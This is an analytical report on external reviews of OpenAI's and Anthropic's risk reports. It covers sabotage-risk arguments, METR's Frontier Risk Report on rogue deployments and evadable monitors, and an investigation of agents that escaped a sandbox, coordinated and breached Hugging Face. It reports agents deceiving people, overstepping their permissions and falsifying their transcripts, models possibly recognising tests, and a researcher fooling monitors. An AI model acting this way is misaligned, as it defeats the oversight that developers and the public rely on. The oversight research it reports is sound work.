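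These gaps don't change the overall picture, but METR's breakdown shows a difference that OpenAI's totals don't. OpenAI acted on most of METR's suggestions for making the simulated attack stronger, but on only a third of its suggestions for further tests. Neither account identifies the four tests or benchmarks that OpenAI did not add, and this is probably the most useful information missing from them. It would show outsiders where an expert saw a gap in the evidence, and other researchers could try to fill that gap now that anyone can download the model.

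### The criteria for "High"

In its remaining urgent recommendation, METR asked OpenAI to provide clear criteria for classifying a model as High and to justify both those criteria and the use of ProtocolQA. OpenAI lists the matching entry as implemented and says it "clarified the preparedness criteria" and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. METR classes the recommendation as partially addressed because OpenAI still had not published clear criteria or a justification for them.

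The framework defines High in words. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) with what the tools available in 2021 could offer. Because ordinary tests can't measure this directly, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High. The Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model below these thresholds is not High, and it can treat a model above them as High or ask for more research. The group also makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on this version, points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the evaluations.

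OpenAI published only one of these scores with gpt-oss, for TroubleshootingBench. For the other biology tests, it gives expert scores without saying which of them, if any, is the threshold. OpenAI says the released gpt-oss was below its indicative thresholds for High, although every model beat the lower of the two expert scores on the tacit-knowledge test. The threshold on that test might be the higher score, or OpenAI might let a poor result on one test outweigh a good result on another. Readers can't tell how close gpt-oss came to High without knowing which explanation is right.

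METR had asked for this kind of information, such as which expert baselines a model would need to exceed. OpenAI replied that its decisions rest on a holistic process and that ProtocolQA measures the ability to detect errors, which its other benchmarks could not measure. The point about ProtocolQA answers part of METR's question, so "partially addressed" is the fairer description. Someone reading only the card would struggle to notice the difference, because OpenAI labels the entry "Preparedness criteria & ProtocolQA requirement" and doesn't mention that the reviewer had asked for a justification.

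OpenAI could publish its thresholds and still leave room for judgement by explaining why it departs from them in a particular case. An attacker would gain very little from knowing what score on a set of harmless troubleshooting questions would concern OpenAI. Judgement is useful because scores can be wrong. An early version of ProtocolQA gave inflated scores, and a rule that turned scores directly into classifications would have repeated the error. Wallace and colleagues also say that their paper does not aim to make the final determination, so it may have been the wrong place for a full set of criteria.

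METR raised the problem again after the paper came out. OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds are, why it chose them or how it registers them.

Pre-registering a threshold means recording it before seeing the results, which prevents a team from changing it to suit them. OpenAI had five biology tests, some with several expert baselines, so a team that chose its thresholds afterwards could probably find a combination that the model failed to reach. If OpenAI fixed its thresholds beforehand and kept to them, its decision on gpt-oss should be more credible, at least to people inside the company who can look up the record.

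OpenAI's reply gives people outside the company little assurance. Researchers who pre-register a study usually deposit the plan somewhere that records the date, so that others can later compare it with the published analysis. Nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison. Even a threshold set early could still have been too high from the start. The Safety Advisory Group also relies on holistic judgement, so its decision may not follow the thresholds. The reply, as METR reports it, does not cover cybersecurity.

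METR acknowledges that pre-registration is difficult in practice. Ideally, it says, a developer would publish its thresholds and not change them for each new model, but this is hard when the developer adds new tests. For example, OpenAI could not know the 80th-percentile score on TroubleshootingBench until its experts had taken the test. It could have committed to using the 80th percentile beforehand, but it has not said whether it did. METR suggests that developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they show each update to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses it.

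In November 2025, a month after METR's post, OpenAI wrote that the reviewers had highlighted "decision-relevant gaps which were addressed" through the recommendation process. METR would not have agreed that all of the gaps had been addressed, since it had just written that it still had concerns about how OpenAI puts its risk thresholds into practice.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the decision to Astra, a model that had come close to Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. OpenAI could use the rewrite to publish the scores that METR asked for.

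### What METR was allowed to publish

METR carried out the review under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit. The passage on the criteria for High originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR removed the mention at OpenAI's request, because OpenAI considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential.

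The edit therefore removed evidence about the one urgent recommendation whose status is in dispute. Comparing drafts is one of the best ways to find out what a review changed, since the first draft shows what the developer planned to write before receiving advice. OpenAI's stated reason applies to all drafts, and METR does not suggest that OpenAI meant to protect this passage in particular. METR also told its readers what kind of material it had removed and why, so they know the evidence exists, but they can't use it to check METR's judgement or OpenAI's.

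In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. It calls them illustrative and does not say which organisations signed which clauses. One excerpt lets assessors use their work non-commercially for research and publication, provided they disclose no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission and OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication.

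The definition of confidential information is broad, covering the assessor's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and OpenAI's non-public models and their outputs. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the time the assessor wants to publish. This applies to individual versions and snapshots, so the release of a finished model does not allow an assessor to discuss an earlier version.

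In the gpt-oss review, METR received transcripts from tests of a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, a version that OpenAI had no reason to make public. Under this clause, those transcripts would have stayed confidential after the release of gpt-oss. METR's recommendations would have counted as work product, so METR would have needed OpenAI's approval to publish them.

OpenAI says that it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. The contract excerpt does not limit OpenAI to those grounds for withholding approval or set a deadline for a reply, although the full agreements may. OpenAI approved METR's post even though it said that OpenAI had not published clear criteria or justified them. The review still left counts in the post that conflict with OpenAI's own card.

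Under another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality generally ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret. If this clause applies to the gpt-oss reviewers, METR might be able to discuss the early draft starting sometime in 2027.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for such agreements. It says they let it share non-public information that assessors need while protecting its intellectual property. The gpt-oss reviewers saw details of the training data that OpenAI kept out of the paper, and it would probably have shared less if it could not control what happened to those details. OpenAI also offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the result. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, by November 2026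 it had added a section on publication and disclosure periods to the rules for evaluators working inside the company.

Sato, of METR, defended a similar publication review of the GPT-5 report as reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as "a robust formal oversight artifact". The same defence applies to the gpt-oss post, but it also means readers should not treat METR's table as a formal audit of OpenAI's list.

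## Published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to 2026

In October 2025, Anthropic published a risk report on one of its models, and METR published a critique of the report at the same time. Readers could see the criticism in METR's own words, how serious METR thought each problem was, and whether it agreed with the report's conclusion. METR published its account of the gpt-oss review the same month, but had not said whether it agreed with the conclusion in that case.

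### The pilot report on sabotage

The report concerned Claude Opus 4, the model whose early snapshot Apollo Research had advised against deploying. Anthropic (2025) used "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible, and it relied on three claims:

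- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then applied these claims to nine possible routes to harm, such as a model corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of its successors. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for future obligations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had already decided that Opus 4 fell below the threshold at which it expected to need such a report, so no release depended on the report and Anthropic could revise the argument without delaying a product.

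In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection concerned how the three claims support one another. Anthropic's tests of the model's goals mean little if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic argued that such deception was very unlikely, because the model would have to plan it without any written reasoning and show almost no other sign of it. METR found this convincing for complicated schemes but not for simple ones, because the model might recognise a test without any written reasoning, particularly if training had discouraged it from writing such thoughts down.

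METR rated two objections of this kind "significant", meaning that they cast real doubt on a claim but did not change the report's conclusion. It still thought hidden misalignment was unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Its other significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR wrote that current systems could conceivably carry out sabotage if Anthropic took no precautions.

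METR also raised some minor objections. Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and the auditors had found the problem. METR replied that the planted behaviours were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them showed little about whether the auditors would find rarer or subtler ones. Anthropic also counted the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, as evidence that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought the two were almost unrelated.

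### What METR saw and how it checked

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review of it, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the evidence it had used to place Opus 4 below its threshold. It also let METR talk to Apollo about the early snapshot. METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5, but this time it also tried to verify the answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact other staff privately. By publication METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's. One interview is very little evidence, though a company has more reason to answer carefully if it knows its staff may be interviewed.

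The follow-up questions achieved more, because they led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. In the published version, Anthropic says that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. This bears directly on METR's main objection, and METR might not have learned of it if it had accepted the checklist as written. Anthropic's first answer was presumably an honest mistake, which any attestation can contain.

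METR published the checklist questions but not Anthropic's answers, and didn't say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. For GPT-5, readers had at least a summary of what OpenAI asserted. The Anthropic review was less open in this respect, even though METR had checked more.

METR also commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version, mainly technical details of training and of how its models differed. It found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, but it asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted passages on how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor. According to the final report, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The report does not include the estimate, which METR relied on but could not directly verify.

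Both documents changed during the review. According to METR, an earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those 12 were new, so METR had dropped more than 11 of the original 23. METR gives these numbers in a footnote and published only the final version, so readers can't see which issues were dropped, or whether Anthropic addressed them with better evidence or by withdrawing a claim. When a developer responds well to criticism, the published review is milder and shows less of what the reviewer contributed.

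### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

METR dealt with this problem in March 2026 by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's next sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the version METR received on 11 February. A second review with the same title assesses a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March, after reading METR's draft. The two reviews share most of their wording, and METR lists the issues it removed from the second.

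Opus 4.6 was already on the market when METR officially began reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on the model. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 dates the report's publication to 10 February, the day before the review began. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that it would have agreed in early February.

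METR had two main objections. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, and it found very little evidence that set an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. METR based part of its case on its own measurements of the model's time horizon, during which it had found 19 runs where Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Cheating on a programming task is very different from sabotage, but METR argued that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some bad behaviour and might have missed more.

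The table follows five of METR's criticisms from the February text to the March text.

| METR's criticism | Text of 11 February | Text of 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic considers mainly one source of misalignment, reinforcement learning | Significant | Removed |
| Anthropic doesn't specify which abilities sabotage would require | Significant | Removed |
| The model may recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial | Significant | Significant |
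| The report lacks a condition about other AI developers using Claude | Significant | Significant |
| Anthropic overstates the result of a staff survey | Minor | Minor |

Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would most plausibly arise from reinforcement learning, when a model learns to exploit flaws in how its tasks are scored. METR objected that they could also come from earlier stages such as pretraining, when a model learns from a vast body of text. After the revision, METR dropped this objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Anthropic evidently made a change that satisfied METR, but METR doesn't quote or describe it.

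The criticism about abilities had a more mixed result. METR wanted Anthropic to state what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage, ideally as a claim that a test could disprove. METR removed this issue too, but its March review still criticizes a "relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Anthropic had apparently clarified what sabotage requires without committing to a claim about how close the model was. METR did not change its rating of the wider claim that Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans.

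Anthropic's revision did not resolve METR's concern about whether the model recognises tests. METR remained "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment, and had raised much the same concern about Opus 4 in October. Rewriting the report could not have settled this, because METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model recognises a test and how its behaviour changes when it does. The six days between METR's draft and Anthropic's revision were probably too few to make those measurements.

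Anthropic lists conditions under which its conclusion would also apply to later models. In its 2025 report, one condition was that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. The February 2026 report omitted this condition, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it because the argument that Claude won't sabotage research at other companies would otherwise be much weaker. The March text still lacked it. Anthropic may have left it out for a good reason. In its broader *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, it expected some other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6, so it might not have been able to promise that the condition held. If that was the reason, explaining it would have helped readers, since the change could have affected how far the whole argument extends.

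Between its February and March reviews, METR removed 2 of its 8 significant issues and 6 of its 15 minor ones, and softened some that it kept. In February, it judged the differences in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 large enough that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. In March, it called them only "plausibly" large enough. METR mentions that it edited a few issues in this way but doesn't list them, so readers have to compare the reviews line by line to find them.

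### Criticisms that Anthropic answered in private

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR during this review, and some of the answers were not included in the sabotage report. Where METR withdrew a criticism because of something Anthropic told it, it marks the issue as resolved by private correspondence. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was less inclined than earlier models to refuse to help with safety research, and METR wanted to know why. METR dropped the point after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but the explanation is still not public.

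METR also disclosed facts that weakened Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had reported results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden harmful task alongside its ordinary work. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made the model look slightly safer, but it also made METR slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments. Anthropic also told METR that an automated scan of its training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them. Staff had then checked those tasks by hand, which largely reassured METR.

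METR examined five redactions and thought that publishing the removed text would have had some downside for Anthropic and done little to improve the public's understanding. It thought Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little downside. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should also have published what Anthropic had said in private correspondence. If a company leaves a fact out of its report altogether, a reviewer has no redaction to assess.

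Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and could have vetoed it because the process was still a pilot. METR changed its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. The veto was a serious formal restriction, but METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future publication reviews to cover only redactions.

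### The review of automated research

METR's next review was harsher. The *Risk Report* of February 2026 covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, and METR examined the section on models that automate research and development. Such models could advance dangerous technologies, including AI itself, faster than institutions can respond. Anthropic judged the risk very low because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research in key fields. In a May announcement, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

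METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. It relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. In the updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR adds that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some issues "critical", its most severe category. METR's ratings therefore depend partly on what happened after the release, so a reader who sees only "significant" could think that the original evidence was nearly good enough.

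Most of the problems came from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey because Opus 4.6 did so well on most of its automated tests of autonomy that they could no longer show the model's limits. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 45%, a risk few people would call very low, and the survey would still have shown that nobody thought the threshold was met.

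METR also thought that the survey encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that it would use their replies to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR's own controlled experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects well.

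Anthropic had also followed up selectively, contacting only the five of 16 employees whose first answers implied a higher risk. Three of them had said that a replacement within three months was likely, and two that it was already possible. After the follow-up, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its March reviews, METR warned that the follow-up might have put pressure on these employees, but it accepted that all five had changed their minds. By May, METR had learned that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a "no" even though that person had never directly said so. METR suggested reporting 15 negative answers and one missing answer. The correction doesn't affect the overall risk much, but METR found it only because it returned to the survey and asked for details.

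Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR's most important objection, which would apply even if the survey were perfect, was that AI could greatly accelerate progress before that point. Its example is a laboratory in which AI systems do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people only choose the direction. Research there would not be fully automated, yet the dangers Anthropic describes could already arise. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research but was "uncertain" whether this was enough to consider the risk low.

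METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. Anthropic assumes that models will automate AI research before fields such as dangerous biology. METR thought this likely, but suggested that Anthropic support it by comparing models with human experts in several fields.

METR's recommendations follow closely from these criticisms. It advised Anthropic to:

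- let employees give any percentage, or at least add an option such as "below 1%"
- survey more people, and report how long they had used the model and with what access
- word the questions neutrally
- track other signs of acceleration, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency and spending on research

METR again published two reviews, an original and an update. Its March update assessed a revised text, but its May update assessed changes that it expected Anthropic to make later. METR removed one significant issue because it expected Anthropic to correct the count of survey answers, and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Both changes would make the report more accurate without adding evidence. Four significant issues remained, including the objection about acceleration.

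### Paired reviews compared with a list

In a paired review, the reviewer decides whether the developer has dealt with a problem. This is a clear advantage over OpenAI's list for gpt-oss, in which OpenAI judged its own compliance. In the Opus 4.6 reviews, METR itself removed issues after reading the new text and published those that remained, so readers can see that Anthropic satisfied METR on some points of reasoning but did not resolve METR's main doubts about the tests. The reviews also show how a reviewer can find the evidence poor and still accept the conclusion, which would be hard to express in a list of adopted changes.

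But METR's pairs track criticisms and don't show what happened to most of its recommendations. Both Opus 4.6 reviews end with the same nine recommendations, which include expanding automatic monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it, and replacing the staff survey with stricter tests of what the model can't do. METR doesn't indicate whether Anthropic accepted, rejected or postponed any of the nine, so their adoption status is unknown. OpenAI's list at least included a status for the recommendations it described.

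The October review contains one partial exception. METR had proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on the model's reasoning, and was pleased that Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction. Anthropic wrote in the pilot report that it had moved away from such pressure in the newer models Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Neither document shows whether METR's advice prompted the change.

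Readers also need the revised reports to judge whether Anthropic has answered a review well, and METR's announcements do not confirm that these were published. METR (2026) wrote in March that it expected Anthropic to update the public sabotage report to resemble the 3 March text in content, though perhaps not in wording. In May it expected similar corrections to the *Risk Report*, which had not yet been made when METR published its announcement. Both times it promised another review if the final changes affected its opinions. It advised readers to refer to the original reviews because those assess the reports as METR first received them.

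METR's reviews and announcements mention no item-by-item reply from Anthropic. Such a reply could be short. Anthropic had already discussed these points with METR in a shared chat channel, so it must have had at least provisional answers to most of them. A table with one line for each issue and recommendation would have combined the strengths of both forms, particularly if METR could have commented on Anthropic's entries.

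### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has included a section on external review since at least version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and aims to have outsiders review these reports in public. Anthropic calls this external review an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

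The terms for a full review are better than those METR worked under. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and recommend ways to reduce risk. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of Anthropic's board, must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. These terms rule out the general veto that Anthropic held over METR's reviews in March and May.

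Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. METR's first Opus 4.6 review appeared 29 days after work began, but the review of automated research took 63 days and the pilot took 69. METR spent much of that time on exchanges with Anthropic, including those that uncovered the training pressure and the missing survey answer. With a strict deadline, METR might have missed both findings.

The external review also comes late. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the Trust. They receive any external feedback that is available by then, but Anthropic may send the report to the reviewers as late as a week after it goes to the board. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust do theirs. The policy's section on external review doesn't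 require Anthropic to answer the reviewers or report which recommendations it adopts.

Anthropic must hold a full review only if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic redacts the report so heavily that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic did not find that Opus 4.6 crossed this threshold, so these rules would not have required METR's reviews.

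METR's work exposed a weakness in both conditions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and METR had found its evidence on that question inadequate. If Anthropic underestimates a model, it also avoids the duty to have an outsider check the estimate. The condition about redactions is no more reliable. The section on automated research contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal monitoring and a survey that Anthropic only summarised. Anthropic had left the full evidence out instead of redacting it, so readers couldn't check it either.

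The July policy covers the kind of acceleration METR had described. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it contributes to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic defines the latter as a doubling of the rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. If normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic doesn't credit METR for this definition in the policy, and a large acceleration just short of a doubling would still fall below the threshold.

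Anthropic applied the policy in a new risk report in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest evaluations no longer detected improvements. Anthropic therefore has to judge the threshold using the softer kinds of evidence that METR had criticised in May. METR had already examined Anthropic and three other developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a period months before the August report.

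The Trust can request an outside review even when the policy doesn't require one, but it had not done so for the August report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also noted this in *Anthropic Risk Report* and wrote that, in the Trust's place, he would at least request one next time.

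## Reviews across companies and after incidents, May to August 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports started from arguments Anthropic had written. For the Frontier Risk Report of 19 May 2026, METR wrote its own argument, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used those models. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but according to its *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have provided access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage.

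### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR wanted to know whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. That depends on what the agents can do, whether they would try to cause harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR tested the agents on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of how an opponent would react.

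To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, its own tests and private reports from companies. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The evidence on safeguards was mixed. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thought a company that monitored this reasoning would probably catch misbehaviour. METR based this judgement partly on information about the models' architecture that only the companies could supply. The monitoring systems in use had caught many harmful actions, but their effectiveness varied, and they could be disabled or fooled.

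METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It said its depth of access let it set this limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

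METR's June summary of the report names a company for only one finding. A METR researcher had spent some weeks inside Anthropic and, acting in place of an AI model, had disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which are roughly the human equivalent of a model's written reasoning. METR attributes its other findings to the companies in general. That is enough when a finding holds for all four, as the one about architecture does. But when METR writes that monitoring systems were "of variable quality", readers can't tell whose were poor, and the company with the worst monitors is under no pressure to reply.

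The companies also had some control over the public evidence. According to METR's announcement, which also appears in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve non-public evidence for the public version. A company could presumably keep an awkward fact out, and nobody would notice the omission in a pooled finding.

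METR's June summary contains no list of recommendations and no replies from the companies, so readers cannot use it to track adoption. METR does argue for one change in practice, periodic assessments of a whole company, which METR thinks are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of a single model at its public release. secureainow went further in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, arguing that Congress should mandate outside evaluation.

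An incident at OpenAI two months later strengthened METR's case. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so a review tied to product launches would have missed it. METR's own assessment could not have covered the model either, because METR had studied February and March, and OpenAI trained the model in May and June.

### The questions OpenAI agreed to

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the agents escaped their isolated environment, coordinated over an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own tests. It announced this the next day.

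By 24 July, AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was working with external advisers and would publish a technical report. On 29 July, it agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research for an independent investigation.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had recently said that such an investigation should establish what the agents had done and why, trace the behaviour to the training that had caused it, and judge whether the developer's planned countermeasures would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

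OpenAI got the narrower kind. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed to answer:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had received
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the hacking benchmark, called ExploitGym, contributed to the misbehaviour

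OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym, and the other six closely matched questions in METR's earlier proposal. Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the agents' conduct in detail, but their mandate did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated the incident, or what it planned to change.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and between 13 and 19 July they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems, but the investigation covered neither episode.

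The exclusions left OpenAI as the main source on its own mistakes. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the message board during an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Press coverage such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings. The 27 June alert fell within the period the investigators covered, but their questions did not include whether OpenAI responded adequately.

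OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these facts, though it was less sure how to judge them. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should" have.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They couldn't query the internal model that had led the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and rely on OpenAI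 to select it.

This selection nearly undermined the investigation. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and reasoning. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but said they could go ahead without it if they clearly described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because that was faster. During their second visit, the investigators sampled messages from the board and found 15 about the attack, but could match only three to an agent in their transcripts. They told OpenAI that they probably had only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated that they had roughly 30%.

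OpenAI then gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier set. It had chosen them with a simple search, much like the one the investigators had proposed. With the new set, the investigators could find the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages.

The additional data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler tampering.

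The investigators also could not read all the evidence because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. In its analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. One of its summaries left out that an agent had used a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

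The investigators did not know why many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and could not tell whether the agents would otherwise have achieved their goal. They did not examine whether the agents had attacked targets unconnected with Hugging Face, because this was out of scope. They also had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so they do not vouch for OpenAI's claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of their work. It limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the others. On the first page, they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from deletions noted in the text. This assurance is useful because a reviewer who disagreed about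 a deletion could have refused to give it.

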